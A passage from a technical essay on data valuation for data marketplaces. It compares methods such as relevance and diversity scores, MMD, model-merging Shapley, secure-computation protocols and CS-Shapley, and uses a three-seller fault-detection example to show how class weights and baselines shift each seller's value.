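2. The buyer computes the covariance matrix BᵀB / n, where n is its number of records, and finds the principal components u₁ to u_d and the variance λᵢ along each.
3. The buyer sends the seller the directions but not the variances.
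4. The seller computes its own spread in each direction, μᵢ = ‖(SᵀS / m) uᵢ‖, where m is its number of records and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector.
5. A broker collects both lists of variances and computes

relevance = [product over i of min(λᵢ, μᵢ) / max(λᵢ, μᵢ)]^(1/d)

diversity = [product over i of |λᵢ − μᵢ| / max(λᵢ, μᵢ)]^(1/d)

(Strictly, μᵢ equals the seller's variance along uᵢ only if uᵢ is also a principal component of the seller's data. Otherwise it is somewhat larger.)

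Amiri and colleagues give an example with two features. The buyer's features have variances of 1 and 0.25, and the seller's features each have a variance of 0.5. The covariance between the two features is 0.1 in each dataset.

| Direction | Buyer's λ | Seller's μ | Smaller / larger | Difference / larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 0.13) | 1.013 | 0.535 | 0.528 | 0.472 |
| (−0.13, 0.99) | 0.237 | 0.484 | 0.490 | 0.510 |

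The relevance is √(0.528 × 0.490) = 0.51 and the diversity is √(0.472 × 0.510) = 0.49. Their sum cannot exceed 1. Amiri and colleagues suggest aiming for about 0.5 each by default, though a buyer with plenty of data may prefer more diversity.

Multiplying the directions together makes diversity zero if the variances match exactly in even one direction, however much the datasets differ in the others.

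In one experiment, the buyer held about 6,000 images of the handwritten digits 0 to 4. Diversity rose and relevance fell as the sellers' digits moved from 0–4 to 5–9, and a seller with all ten digits scored close to 0.5 on both. Images of sandals and coats scored even higher on diversity, and pure noise scored highest. The scores were also sensible for census records and photographs of faces. These experiments compare the scores with the known contents of each dataset, so they don't show that a buyer who follows the scores will get a better model.

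The method cannot detect wrong labels because its formulas use only features. Suppose a seller's sensor readings have the same spread as the buyer's, but every normal machine is labeled "faulty" and every faulty one "normal". Then μᵢ = λᵢ in every direction, so the seller gets a relevance of 1 and a diversity of 0, the same scores as a seller with the same readings and correct labels.

It can also miss a class that the buyer lacks. Suppose the buyer owns P's records, and faulty machines run 20 degrees hotter on average than normal ones but vary by the same amount. Shifting each dataset to an average of zero removes the only difference between the two kinds of machine. Q and R then both get a relevance of 1 and a diversity of 0, although R's data would raise accuracy by 0.06 and Q's by nothing. Amiri and colleagues mention comparing averages as a possible extension.

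Faults that change the spread would raise R's diversity, but so would noise. In experiments, Amiri and colleagues also dropped directions in which the buyer's variance was below 0.01, so a sensor that stays constant on normal machines and jumps on faulty ones could drop out of the calculation. The formulas also leave out the size of the dataset.

In *Private, Augmentation-Robust and Task-Agnostic Data Valuation Approach for Data Marketplace*, Jahani-Nezhad, Moradi and colleagues (2024) raise another objection. A seller can rotate, crop or recolour images the buyer already has, and the copies will look diverse. Their method, PriArTa, first passes the images through a network trained to give an image and its altered copies nearly the same description. A second network summarises each dataset's descriptions as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, and the seller adds noise to its summary before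 sending it. The buyer then calculates the distance between the two distributions from their averages and covariances. Because it compares averages, PriArTa could detect the hotter machines in the example above, but it doesn't use labels either.

### The distribution behind a preview

Marketplaces such as Snowflake let buyers inspect a sample before they pay. Buyers also want to know about the sample's source, since they may be buying a much larger dataset or a continuing stream. In *Data Distribution Valuation*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) value the source by its distance from a reference distribution, which represents the data the buyer wants.

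They use a distance called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It needs a similarity function that is 1 for identical records and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. Then

MMD² = average similarity within the sample + average similarity within the reference − 2 × average similarity between the two

The value is −MMD, so the best possible value is zero. If a share ε of a seller's data comes from an unwanted source, the value is −ε times the distance between that source and the reference. A seller with 30% of its data from that source therefore scores three times as far below zero as one with 10%.

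Xu and colleagues also work out how big a difference between two samples must be before the buyer can trust it. With samples of m and m′ records and a reference of m* records, the values must differ by more than

2 × [b + √(1/m) + √(1/m′) + 2√(1/m*)]

where b is an allowance for error that depends on the confidence required. With 1,000 records from each seller, 10,000 in the reference and 95% confidence, b is about 0.10 and the required difference is 0.36. The largest possible MMD is 1.41, so a preview of this size reliably separates only very different sellers. Ten times as much data in every sample reduces the required difference to 0.11. This is a worst-case guarantee, and smaller samples often give the right ranking.

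A buyer without a reference can pool equal amounts of data from every seller. The pool is misleading if most of the sellers have unsuitable data, and it lowers the value of rare data. In the three-seller market, let D be the distance between data from normal machines and data from faulty ones. An equal pool is two-thirds normal, so P and Q are worth −0.33D and R is worth −0.67D. A correct reference with 90% normal machines lowers R's value further, to −0.9D, and raises P's and Q's to −0.1D. The method scores each seller separately by how closely its data resembles the target, so it ranks R last even when the buyer already owns P's data and needs R's.

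To test the method, Xu and colleagues created sellers whose data mixed a wanted source with an unwanted one. They trained a model on each seller's data, tested it on the wanted source, and correlated the test results with the values the method had assigned. In one test they mixed CIFAR-10 images with CIFAR-100 images, and in the other they mixed two collections of computer-network traffic. Class-wise Shapley scores data by its effect on its own class and on the others. LAVA measures how each record affects the distance between the training and validation data.

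| Method | Images, true reference | Images, pooled | Network traffic, true reference | Network traffic, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAVA | −0.907 | −0.924 | 0.254 | −0.159 |
| DAVINZ | −0.437 | −0.481 | −0.201 | −0.529 |
| Class-wise Shapley | 0.889 | −0.874 | 0.451 | 0.256 |
| MMD | 0.763 | 0.564 | 0.584 | 0.461 |
| MMD with labels | 0.989 | – | 0.562 | – |

LAVA and DAVINZ did badly, but Xu and colleagues point out that neither was designed for data contaminated in this way. Class-wise Shapley's results on images went from very good to nearly backwards without the true reference. MMD became less accurate, but its ranking was still roughly right. It did better still at predicting house prices, with a correlation of 0.896 using the true reference and 0.767 using the pool. The version of MMD with labels compares the predictions of a model trained on each seller's data, and it requires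 a labelled reference. Using labels made a large difference on images and almost none on network traffic.

### Merging models for several tasks

A buyer may want one model that can do several jobs, such as classifying reviews and answering questions. Alipour and Amiri (2026), in *Efficient Decentralized Multi-task Dataset Valuation via Model Merging*, estimate Shapley values for this buyer without training on any combination of datasets. Every seller starts from the same pretrained model and continues training it on its own data. The change in the parameters is the seller's *task vector*. To imitate a model trained on several sellers' data together, one adds up their task vectors:

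merged model = pretrained model + α × (sum of the sellers' task vectors)

where α is an adjustable scale. The buyer scores each merged model on a validation set for each task and averages the results. These averages serve as the utilities in the ordinary Shapley formula. With ten sellers, exact values normally require 1,024 trainings. Merging requires ten, plus 1,024 rounds of addition and scoring.

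Alipour and Amiri compared the estimates with exact Shapley values, computed by retraining models. Their language market had nine sellers, each with a public dataset of reviews, paraphrases or questions. Their vision market had ten sellers, with images of digits, animals, scenes and land. They also tested DU-Shapley, which retrains models on random selections of the sellers' data. The figures are rank correlations between each method's estimates and the exact values.

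| Market | Buyer's tasks | Model merging | DU-Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 2 | 0.932 | 0.866 |
| Language | 3 | 0.862 | 0.818 |
| Language | 4 | 0.800 | 0.853 |
| Language | 5 | 0.827 | 0.879 |
| Vision | 4 | 0.884 | 0.929 |

Merging ranked the language sellers better when the buyer had two or three tasks and worse when it had four or five, which is a little disappointing because the method is meant for buyers with many tasks. Its numerical errors on language stayed lower throughout, however. Alipour and Amiri prove an upper bound on the error, but for a fixed α the bound grows with the square of the number of sellers.

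Sellers may not want to reveal their models either. In the privacy protocol, each seller subtracts a random mask from its parameters before sending them, and the buyer separately receives the sum of the masks. The buyer can then recover the merged model but not its parts. Sellers also scramble the order of the parameters differently for each group, since otherwise the buyer could work out R's model by subtracting the model of P and Q from the model of P, Q and R. But the sellers in a group share their masks, so a buyer who colludes with one of them could uncover the other sellers' models.

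The private version also leaves out every contribution to a group of fewer than two sellers, because a "merged" model from one seller is just that seller's model. This drops a fifth of the Shapley weight with ten sellers and two-thirds with three, leaving only the leave-one-out term in the three-seller case. There, the values of P and Q fall from 0.443 to 0 and R's falls from 0.073 to 0.02, which reverses the ranking. The protocol also does not verify that a seller trained its model on the data it will deliver.

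### Valuing data that neither side will reveal

The most direct way to value data before a sale is to train a model on it and test the result. *Private Data Valuation and Fair Payment in Data Marketplaces* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a problem with each party who could do this. A buyer who has already received the data has little reason to pay for it, which is Arrow's information paradox. Sellers could manipulate the result, and a broker might collude with one side. The buyer's test set may also be confidential, for example if it contains patients' records.

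Secure multi-party computation lets the parties calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs. The basic technique is to split every number into random-looking shares. Suppose the seller's number is 25 and the buyer's is 10. The seller splits 25 into 61 and −36 and gives the buyer −36. The buyer splits 10 into 4 and 6 and gives the seller 6. The seller now holds 61 + 6 = 67 and the buyer holds −36 + 4 = −32, which are shares of the total, 35. They can keep calculating with the shares and combine them only at the end to reveal the score. Multiplications and comparisons require messages back and forth, so running a neural network this way is slow.

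Tian and colleagues avoid training inside the secure computation. The buyer trains a second model on a small sample from each seller to predict the accuracy that any set of records would produce. The parties then run this predictor securely on the full datasets and calculate Shapley values from its predictions. The computation also gives the buyer an encrypted copy of the data, and the seller can collect payment only by publishing the key. This ensures that the buyer receives the same data that the parties valued. The quality of the samples limits the predictor's accuracy, and the system mainly values unlabelled data, so it would not detect bad labels.

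### Utility signalling

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Private Utility Signaling for Data Markets*, compute the utility itself in secret. A seller could cheat by tampering with the calculation or by entering better data than it plans to sell. The protocol addresses both:

1. The seller publishes a hash of its dataset, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data.
2. The seller and buyer split the dataset and the test set into shares. Each share carries an authentication code that exposes tampering.
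3. They recompute the hash from the shares and stop if it doesn't match.
4. They calculate the agreed score and reveal only that.

Checking the whole hash is slow. For a market with 65,536 records, scoring a trained logistic regression with the full check took 208 minutes, nearly all of it spent on the hash. Checking a random selection of blocks instead cut the total to about four seconds. At that setting, the protocol has a 95% chance of catching a seller who alters 5% of the blocks but less than a 50% chance of catching one who alters 1%, which could matter if the valuable records are a rare class. A stricter setting catches a 1% alteration with 99% probability and still takes less than a minute.

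On handwritten digits, logistic regression scored up to 92.4% in about five seconds, and a small neural network scored up to 97.6% in about 90 seconds. The timings for scoring models exclude training, which the seller can do on its own computers. If it does, the hash confirms which dataset the seller committed to, but not that the model was trained on that dataset.

For several sellers, Peng and colleagues ran the nearest-neighbour Shapley calculation on shares. They also timed Shapley calculations for three sellers with several models, this time including training. With 65,536 records, logistic regression took 43 minutes, nearest neighbours 3.4 hours, a neural network 7.6 hours and a decision tree almost 35 hours. All these tests simulated the parties on one machine with a fast network, so the calculations would take longer on computers in different cities.

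### SecDVA and larger models

Peng and colleagues' protocol treats the buyer's model as public. SecDVA keeps the model secret as well as the data, and supports transformers, the type of network behind most current AI models. The trading platform supplies random numbers that speed up the calculation. The platform doesn't see the data, but it must follow the rules and not collude with either side.

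Wang and colleagues also replace the hash with a commitment that is much faster to check. Checking a 32-megabyte dataset took 2 milliseconds, compared with 119 seconds for Peng and colleagues' sampled check using a standard hash. Peng and colleagues' check took 3.5 seconds with a faster hash, but Wang and colleagues argue that this hash is too weak because a determined seller could find two datasets with the same code.

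The valuation itself still takes a lot of time and network traffic. Calculating the parameter change for ViT-Tiny, a very small transformer by current standards, took 8,572 seconds and 6,674 gigabytes of communication on a 10-gigabit-per-second network, apparently for a single batch of 32 records. If so, processing 5,000 records one batch at a time would take about 15 days and a petabyte of traffic. At one gigabit per second, sending the data for one batch would take nearly 15 hours. The secret calculation also gives a slightly different parameter change from the ordinary one, with a cosine similarity of 0.933 (1 would mean the same direction). The correlations of 0.825 to 0.971 come from the ordinary version.

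### A misleading test set

Both protocols commit the seller to its data, but neither ensures that the buyer chooses test data honestly. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a buyer could enter poor test data to get a low score and bargain down the price. They consider this hard to do without knowing the seller's data, and leave the problem for future work.

A buyer may easily be able to make a seller's data look less valuable by choosing the test set. Suppose the factory owner has P's records and wants R's. The owner knows from R's advertising that R sells records of faulty machines, so the owner submits a test set containing only normal machines. P's data alone scores 1.00 on it, and adding R's data reduces the score to 0.98. The protocol correctly reports that R's data makes the model worse on this test set, though it would add 0.06 on a representative one.

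One defence is to set the price first and show the score only to the buyer, who then gains nothing from making it low. But the seller can no longer charge more when the data turns out to be better than expected.

A buyer can also use test sets to extract information. Peng and colleagues give the example of Amazon counting how many of its customers appear in an Instagram dataset. If Amazon submitted a list with one name, the count would reveal whether that person was in the data. Secure computation hides everything except the answer, so a seller still has to limit which questions a buyer can ask and how many.

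## How class changes what data is worth

A classifier's accuracy is the average of its recall on each class, weighted by how common that class is in the validation set. In the factory, the weights are 0.9 for normal machines and 0.1 for faulty ones. The classifier correctly labels 882 of the 900 normal machines and 78 of the 100 faulty ones, which gives the accuracy of 0.96 found earlier.

The same holds for any number of classes:

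U(S) = Σ w(c) · (recall of class c after training on S)

where w(c) is the share of validation examples that belong to class c. These weights have nothing to do with the sellers' data. If the owner put equal numbers of normal and faulty machines in the validation set, the weights would change to 0.5 and 0.5, and every seller's value would change with them.

### Splitting a value by class

Since accuracy is a weighted sum of recalls, a seller's marginal contribution to accuracy is the same weighted sum of its marginal contributions to each recall. Semivalues are averages of marginal contributions, so they split in the same way:

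value of i = Σ w(c) · (value of i when the score is the recall of class c)

The split is exact and follows from linearity. It needs no extra training and almost no extra work. Whoever scores the models only has to count the correct answers separately for each class.

In the three-seller market, this means scoring each set of data twice.

| Training data | Recall, normal | Recall, faulty |
|---|---|---|
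| None | 0 | 0 |
| P, Q, or both | 1 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 1 |
| R with P, Q, or both | 0.98 | 0.78 |

Calculating Shapley values from each column gives every seller a normal part and a faulty part.

| Seller | Normal part | Faulty part |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.497 | −0.037 |
| Q | 0.497 | −0.037 |
| R | −0.013 | 0.853 |
| **Sum** | **0.98** | **0.78** |

R's normal part is negative because R's data causes false alarms. In the four orders where R arrives after P or Q, recall for normal machines falls from 1 to 0.98. P's faulty part is negative because a model trained only on R's data classifies every machine as faulty, which makes it useless to a buyer but gives it a recall of 1 for faulty machines. When P arrives next, that recall drops to 0.78.

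Weighting the parts by 0.9 and 0.1 gives back the values under plain accuracy:

P: 0.9 × 0.497 + 0.1 × (−0.037) = 0.443

R: 0.9 × (−0.013) + 0.1 × 0.853 = 0.073

R has by far the largest part in the table. Its value is low only because that part has a weight of one tenth in the accuracy.

### Changing the weights

With the parts known, it is easy to calculate the values for any other weights.

| Weight on faulty machines | P | Q | R |
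|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.491 | 0.491 | −0.005 |
| 10% (plain accuracy) | 0.443 | 0.443 | 0.073 |
| 36% | 0.305 | 0.305 | 0.299 |
| 50% (balanced accuracy) | 0.230 | 0.230 | 0.420 |
| 69% | 0.129 | 0.129 | 0.584 |

R is worth more than P when the faulty class has a weight above about 36%, and more than P and Q combined when the weight is above 52%. Below 1.5%, R's value is negative, because its few false alarms outweigh all the faults it helps to find. The model and the sellers' records are the same in every row.

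A buyer could base the weights on what mistakes cost. Suppose a missed fault costs the factory $10,000 and a false alarm costs $500. Among 1,000 machines, missing all 100 faulty ones would cost $1,000,000 and false alarms on all 900 normal ones would cost $450,000, so the faulty class should have a weight of 1,000/1,450, or 69%. With one machine in ten faulty, R is worth more than P whenever a missed fault costs more than about five times as much as a false alarm. Plain accuracy counts both mistakes equally, although they rarely cost the same when the task is detecting faults, diseases or fraud.

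The choice of weights can matter more than the choice of semivalue. Leave-one-out and Shapley gave completely different results for R under plain accuracy, but all four semivalues compared earlier rank R first under balanced accuracy.

| Method | P, plain | R, plain | P, balanced | R, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Banzhaf | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Shapley | 0.443 | 0.073 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
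| Beta Shapley (α=2, β=1) | 0.593 | 0.08 | 0.313 | 0.44 |

The least core isn't linear, so a seller's value under balanced accuracy doesn't split into a part for each class. Under balanced accuracy, the least core gives R 0.38 and the others 0.25 each, but solving it separately for each class's recall and averaging the results would give R 0.435.

Under balanced accuracy, P still gets credit for a model that labels everything normal, although that model's score of 0.50 is no better than a coin toss. If the marketplace scores an empty dataset at 0.50 instead of 0, the sellers have only 0.88 − 0.50 = 0.38 to divide. R then gets 0.253, and P and Q get 0.063 each. Neither kind of data is useful without the other, but R is worth four times as much as P because P, unlike R, has a substitute.

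Raising the weight of a rare class also makes the data values noisier. With only 100 faulty machines in the validation set, the measured recall of 0.78 has a standard error of about 0.04. Plain accuracy gives this recall a weight of one tenth and has a standard error of about 0.006. Balanced accuracy gives it a weight of one half and has a standard error of about 0.021, three and a half times as large. The remedy is to collect more faulty machines for the validation set and choose the weights separately, so that the mix of examples doesn't determine them.

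Scoring a classifier by the probabilities it assigns, rather than by its accuracy, may also help. One new training record seldom changes the label the classifier gives any particular machine, but it may change how confident the classifier is. In *P-Shapley*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2024) calculate values from these probabilities and prove that sampling gives more stable estimates with them than with accuracy. If the score is the average probability of the correct label, it splits by class exactly as accuracy does.

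### Records that harm their own class

So far, the weights have been the same for every seller. In *CS-SHAPLEY*, Schoch, Xu and Ji (2022) propose a score that depends on the class of the record being valued. When training a logistic regression on photographs from CIFAR-10, they found two records from the same class that raised overall accuracy by the same amount, although one helped the model recognise that class and the other made it worse at this. They argue that a record that harms its own class may be mislabelled or otherwise faulty and should get a lower value.

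In a hypothetical example, a validation set has 500 cars and 500 trucks, and the model labels 400 of each correctly. Records i and j are both labeled "car". Adding i raises the number of correctly labeled cars to 420 and leaves trucks at 400. Adding j lowers cars to 390 and raises trucks to 430. Either addition raises accuracy from 0.80 to 0.82.

Schoch and colleagues score a model by

v = a · eᵇ

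Here a is the in-class accuracy, the number of correct answers on the record's own class divided by the size of the whole validation set. The out-of-class accuracy, b, is the number of correct answers on all the other classes divided by the same total, so a + b is ordinary accuracy.

| Training data | a (cars) | b (trucks) | Accuracy | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.597 |
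| With i | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.627 |
| With j | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.600 |

Record i raises the score by 0.030 and record j by only 0.003. The method therefore distinguishes the two, but it still assigns j a small positive value even though j harms its own class.

Schoch and colleagues point out that replacing accuracy with another overall score, such as F1, would not solve the problem. Splitting the score by class does show the difference, since record i contributes +0.02 on cars and nothing on trucks, while j contributes −0.01 on cars and +0.03 on trucks. A marketplace could flag suspicious records by looking for a negative contribution to their own class, without using an exponential.

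The exponential sets a rate of exchange between the classes. For small changes, v rises if

(change in a) + a × (change in b) > 0

so a point of out-of-class accuracy is worth a points of in-class accuracy. The rate cannot exceed the class's share of the validation set, which makes it very low for a rare class. When valuing one of R's records against the finished factory model, a is 0.078. The record gets credit if it helps the model find one more fault at the cost of up to twelve more false alarms. For P's records a is 0.882, so a record gets a tiny amount of credit if it avoids one false alarm and misses one more fault.

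Accepting twelve false alarms to catch one fault is worthwhile if a missed fault costs the buyer twenty times as much as a false alarm, but not if it costs five times as much. The formula sets this rate by how common the class is and how well the model recognises it, without accounting for the buyer's costs.

Schoch and colleagues call the second factor, eᵇ, a discount, which is a little confusing because it is never below 1. Under the formula, the score rises with out-of-class accuracy, although a summary by appliedAI, a German institute, describes it as falling.

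### Averaging over the other classes

A record's effect on its own class depends on which records of other classes the model has seen. CS-Shapley therefore calculates the value of a record in class y as follows:

1. Draw a random subset E of the training records from all other classes, and keep it fixed.
2. Put the records of class y in a random order and add them to E one at a time. Retrain after each addition, and credit the change in v to the record just added.
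3. Repeat with new subsets and average the credits. Schoch and colleagues used 500 subsets.
4. Rescale the values for the class, then move on to the next class.

If class y has k training records, step 2 estimates

value of i given E = (1/k) · Σ [v(S with i, and E) − v(S and E)] / C(k−1, |S|)

where the sum covers all the sets S of class-y records that don't contain i. This is the ordinary Shapley formula with only the k records of one class as players. Schoch and colleagues print n, the size of the whole training set, in place of k. Semmler and de Benito Delgado (2024), who repeated their experiments in *[Re] Classwise-Shapley values for data valuation*, use the class size, which is correct. The difference is large for a rare class. With R's 100 records in a training set of 1,000, the printed formula would put 90% of the weight on a record's contribution when no other faulty machine is present.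 The error doesn't affect the experiments, because the software adds records in random orders and never uses the coefficient.

Step 1 selects every subset of the other classes with equal probability, as Banzhaf does. With 900 normal records, E nearly always contains between 400 and 500 of them, so a faulty record is almost never credited with turning an empty dataset into a model that labels everything faulty. The first of P's records is added to a dataset that already contains about 50 faulty machines, so it is credited with helping the model distinguish normal machines from faulty ones. This largely removes the initial jump that inflates P's and Q's ordinary Shapley values.

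### The two properties behind the formula

Schoch and colleagues derive the score a · eᵇ from two conditions. They assume that the score is a product f(a) · g(b), where f and g are continuous and increasing and f(0) · g(0) = 0.

**Priority of in-class accuracy.** Any in-class accuracy a above zero must score higher than zero in-class accuracy, even if every out-of-class example is wrong in the first case and right in the second: f(a) · g(0) > f(0) · g(1).

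**Additivity and discounting.** If one divides the validation examples into two parts, the in-class values must add and the out-of-class weights must multiply:

f(a₁ + a₂) · g(b₁ + b₂) = [f(a₁) + f(a₂)] · g(b₁) · g(b₂)

The proof starts by letting a shrink towards zero in the first condition, which shows that f(0) · g(1) can't be above zero. Since g(1) is positive, f(0) = 0. If all the in-class examples are in one part, the second condition becomes g(b₁ + b₂) = g(b₁) · g(b₂), which only an exponential satisfies. If there are no out-of-class examples, it becomes f(a₁ + a₂) = f(a₁) + f(a₂), so f is a straight line through zero. The score must therefore be a · cᵇ, up to a constant factor, for some c above 1. Schoch and colleagues choose c = e.

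The first condition is hard to defend as a description of what buyers want. For R's records, it ranks a model that finds one fault and gets all 900 normal machines wrong above a model that finds no faults and gets every normal machine right. The second model is useless, but the first would have the factory inspecting all 900 normal machines. The condition makes more sense as a rule for judging records, since a record labelled "faulty" that doesn't help to find any faults probably isn't serving its purpose.

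Adding up the in-class values is reasonable if every fault is equally serious. If the class mixes cracked casings with failing brakes, a simple sum is less reasonable, and the buyer could weight the examples or split the class in two.

I can find no commercial argument for multiplying the out-of-class weights.

A score of a · (1 + b), where a is accuracy on the record's own class and b is accuracy on the others, would also put the record's own class first and reward accuracy on the others. It fails the theorem's conditions only because its weights don't multiply. appliedAI calls the value of the proof questionable, since the conditions "are exactly tailored to be fulfilled by the chosen utility". The theorem also doesn't fix c, which sets how much the other classes count. A point of out-of-class accuracy is worth a · ln(c) points of in-class accuracy. Because that rate depends on a, no choice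 of c makes it the same for common and rare classes.

With more than two classes, the formula groups all the other classes together. Covertype, one of the test datasets, has seven classes, and the two largest make up 85% of it. A record that ruins the model's recall for a class with 0.5% of the examples can reduce b by at most 0.005.

### What rescaling does to a rare class

The score also depends on whose record is being valued. The finished factory model scores 0.882 × e^0.078 = 0.954 for P's and Q's records, but 0.078 × e^0.882 = 0.188 for R's. A marketplace can't divide one payment using two different totals, so it needs a common scale.

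Schoch and colleagues normalise the values in each class by the in-class accuracy of a model trained on all the data, to satisfy efficiency. Their one-sentence description most naturally means that they rescale each class's values to add up to that accuracy. The normal records would then total 0.882 and the faulty ones 0.078, which add up to 0.96, the model's overall accuracy.

On this reading, CS-Shapley hardly changes what the three sellers get. P and Q share the normal class's 0.882 equally, and R gets the whole 0.078.

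| Method | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, plain accuracy | 0.443 | 0.443 | 0.073 |
| CS-Shapley, rescaled | 0.441 | 0.441 | 0.078 |
| Shapley, balanced accuracy | 0.230 | 0.230 | 0.420 |

The method reorders the records within a class, but the class's total still depends on how common the class is in the validation set. R can't get more than 0.1, however much its data improves the model. If a second seller of data on faulty machines joined the market, the two would split the class's total.

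Rarity can still raise the value of a single record. R's 100 records are worth 0.00078 each on average, compared with 0.00098 for a normal record. If 20 faulty records were enough to produce the same model, each would be worth 0.0039, four times as much as a normal record. R's total would be the same, but it would be divided among fewer records.

A marketplace that wants to pay more for rare classes could rescale to different totals. If each class's total is half its recall, the normal class gets 0.49 and the faulty class 0.39, so R would get 0.39 and P and Q would get 0.245 each. These shares are close to the ordinary Shapley division under balanced accuracy. Either way, someone has to choose the class weights.

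### The original experiments

Schoch and colleagues tested CS-Shapley on nine datasets, five tabular and four image, with four kinds of classifier. They kept each dataset's natural class proportions, whereas earlier studies had balanced them artificially. They compared CS-Shapley with leave-one-out, Beta Shapley and truncated Monte Carlo, which estimates ordinary Shapley values by sampling.

In the removal test, they deleted training records one at a time, starting with the highest-valued, and retrained the classifier after each deletion. If a method values records well, accuracy should fall quickly. They measured the fall by the weighted accuracy drop, which gives early losses more weight. In the label test, they shuffled the labels of 20% of the training records and searched for the mislabelled ones as Ghorbani and Zou had. The score for this test is the area under the precision-recall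 curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.2 for a random one.

The table shows the results for logistic regression, with higher numbers better in both tests.

| Dataset | Largest class | Removal, CS-Shapley | Removal, Monte Carlo | Labels, CS-Shapley | Labels, Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 95.5% | 0.053 | 0.007 | 0.816 | 0.689 |
| Phoneme | 70.6% | 0.154 | 0.009 | 0.575 | 0.535 |
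| Diabetes | 65.1% | 0.114 | 0.059 | 0.441 | 0.355 |
| CPU | 53.3% | 0.036 | 0.022 | 0.785 | 0.779 |
| MNIST, two digits | 51.9% | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.831 | 0.815 |
| CIFAR-10, two classes | 50% | 0.119 | 0.108 | 0.450 | 0.429 |
| Fashion-MNIST, two classes | 50% | 0.091 | 0.082 | 0.570 | 0.554 |
| Covertype, seven classes | 48.8% | 0.293 | 0.250 | 0.706 | 0.766 |
| MNIST, ten digits | about 10% | 0.128 | 0.117 | 0.877 | 0.933 |

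With one of the two classifiers, CS-Shapley beat Monte Carlo on every dataset in the removal test. Its lead was at least 0.043 on the four imbalanced datasets (Click, Phoneme, Diabetes and Covertype) and at most 0.014 on the other five. One would hope for a larger lead on imbalanced data from a method designed around classes, but the pattern disappears with the other classifier, a support vector machine, where CS-Shapley tied on Click and lost on Covertype. In the label test, it won on all seven two-class datasets with both classifiers, but lost to Monte Carlo in three of the four tests with more than two classes.

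All four methods had a weighted drop of 0.004 on Click with the support vector machine. Schoch and colleagues note that this classifier usually needs extra adjustments for highly imbalanced data.

The removal test is a poor guide to the value of rare data because it measures the fall in overall accuracy. Deleting every rare record in Click would leave a model that always predicts the common class and is still right 95.5% of the time. A method that correctly ranked the rare records highest could therefore look mediocre. Measuring the fall in each class's recall would have been more informative.

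### The 2024 reproduction

Semmler and de Benito Delgado used the same datasets and classifiers, ran every experiment 20 times, and added Banzhaf values and the least core. They estimated Banzhaf values by scoring 5,000 random sets of records. A record's value is the average score of the sets that contain it minus the average score of the sets that don't, so each score contributes to every record's value. This took about a hundredth as many training runs as the Shapley methods.

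With logistic regression, Banzhaf beat CS-Shapley in the removal test on eight of the nine datasets. The exception was Covertype, whose smallest class has 0.5% of the records. On Click, every method except Banzhaf failed, and accuracy did not fall noticeably until more than 40% of the training records were removed.

Banzhaf did poorly at finding wrong labels, and Semmler and de Benito Delgado recommend CS-Shapley for that task. But in their detailed results, ordinary Monte Carlo Shapley usually had a better median score than CS-Shapley. CS-Shapley was clearly ahead only on Click and Covertype, the two most imbalanced datasets, so it may have a real advantage on imbalanced data. However, in the original experiment with logistic regression, it did worse than Monte Carlo Shapley on Covertype.

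They also counted the records that motivated CS-Shapley, which raise overall accuracy but lower accuracy on their own class. These records were fairly common in four datasets, in some cases about 40% as numerous as the records that raise both. CS-Shapley seemed to benefit from them on CPU and Diabetes but not on Fashion-MNIST, and overall there was no clear relationship between how common they were and how well it performed. Its successes may come as much from its sampling method as from its scoring formula.

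The two studies also disagree about whether values calculated with one model work for another. Schoch and colleagues estimated that valuing Covertype directly with a small neural network would take nearly four months. They found that values from a logistic regression worked well for the network. Semmler and de Benito Delgado saw similar behaviour on most datasets. But when they used the logistic regression values for gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, every method was ineffective on five of the nine datasets. They found no characteristic of the data that a buyer could use to choose a model in advance.

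The rankings were also unstable. Across the 20 runs, with the same data and a classifier that involves no randomness, no records stayed consistently among the most valuable under Monte Carlo Shapley or Beta Shapley. CS-Shapley and Banzhaf were more stable, but their stability was still poor on most datasets. Most records have similar values near zero, so a small sampling error can reorder them. For this reason, and because scarce data makes the values unstable and potentially unfair, Semmler and de Benito Delgado doubt that Shapley-based methods or the least core are suitable for data markets. They recommend using the values to choose which records a person should inspect.

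## How the choice of score and test data moves value between sellers

More sampling would make these rankings steadier, but even exact values depend on the choice of utility function. Shapley's axioms determine how to divide credit under a given utility function, but not which function to use. That choice includes class weights, along with seemingly technical details that can determine which seller gets the most.

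### The score for no data

In the three-seller market, having no data scores 0. But a buyer with no data could guess at random and be right half the time, so a score of 0.50 is just as reasonable. This changes only one of the eight scores. R arrives first in two of the six orders, and its contribution there falls from 0.10 to 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.40. Its Shapley value becomes

(1/3) × (−0.40) + (2/3) × 0.06 = −0.093

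It was 0.073 before. R's value is now negative, although adding R's data to P's and Q's still raises accuracy from 0.90 to 0.96.

With n sellers, raising the no-data score by c lowers every Shapley value by c/n, because each seller comes first in 1/n of the possible orders. The ranking and the gaps between sellers stay the same, but their shares of the total change. Under a proportional payment rule, R would go from receiving 7.6% of the money to owing the marketplace a fifth of it.

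The factory owner could also label every machine normal without buying any data, which scores 0.90. If this default replaces random guessing as the baseline, R's value drops to −0.227, even though the owner needs R's data to beat 0.90. A model trained only on R's data scores 0.10, so the formula counts R as lowering the score from 0.90 to 0.10. An owner would instead keep the default whenever the trained model is worse. R alone then also scores 0.90, and R gets two thirds of the total.

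| No-data score | P | Q | R | R's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.443 | 0.443 | 0.073 | 7.6% |
| 0.50 | 0.277 | 0.277 | −0.093 | −20% |
| 0.90 | 0.143 | 0.143 | −0.227 | −378% |
| 0.90, worse models discarded | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 67% |

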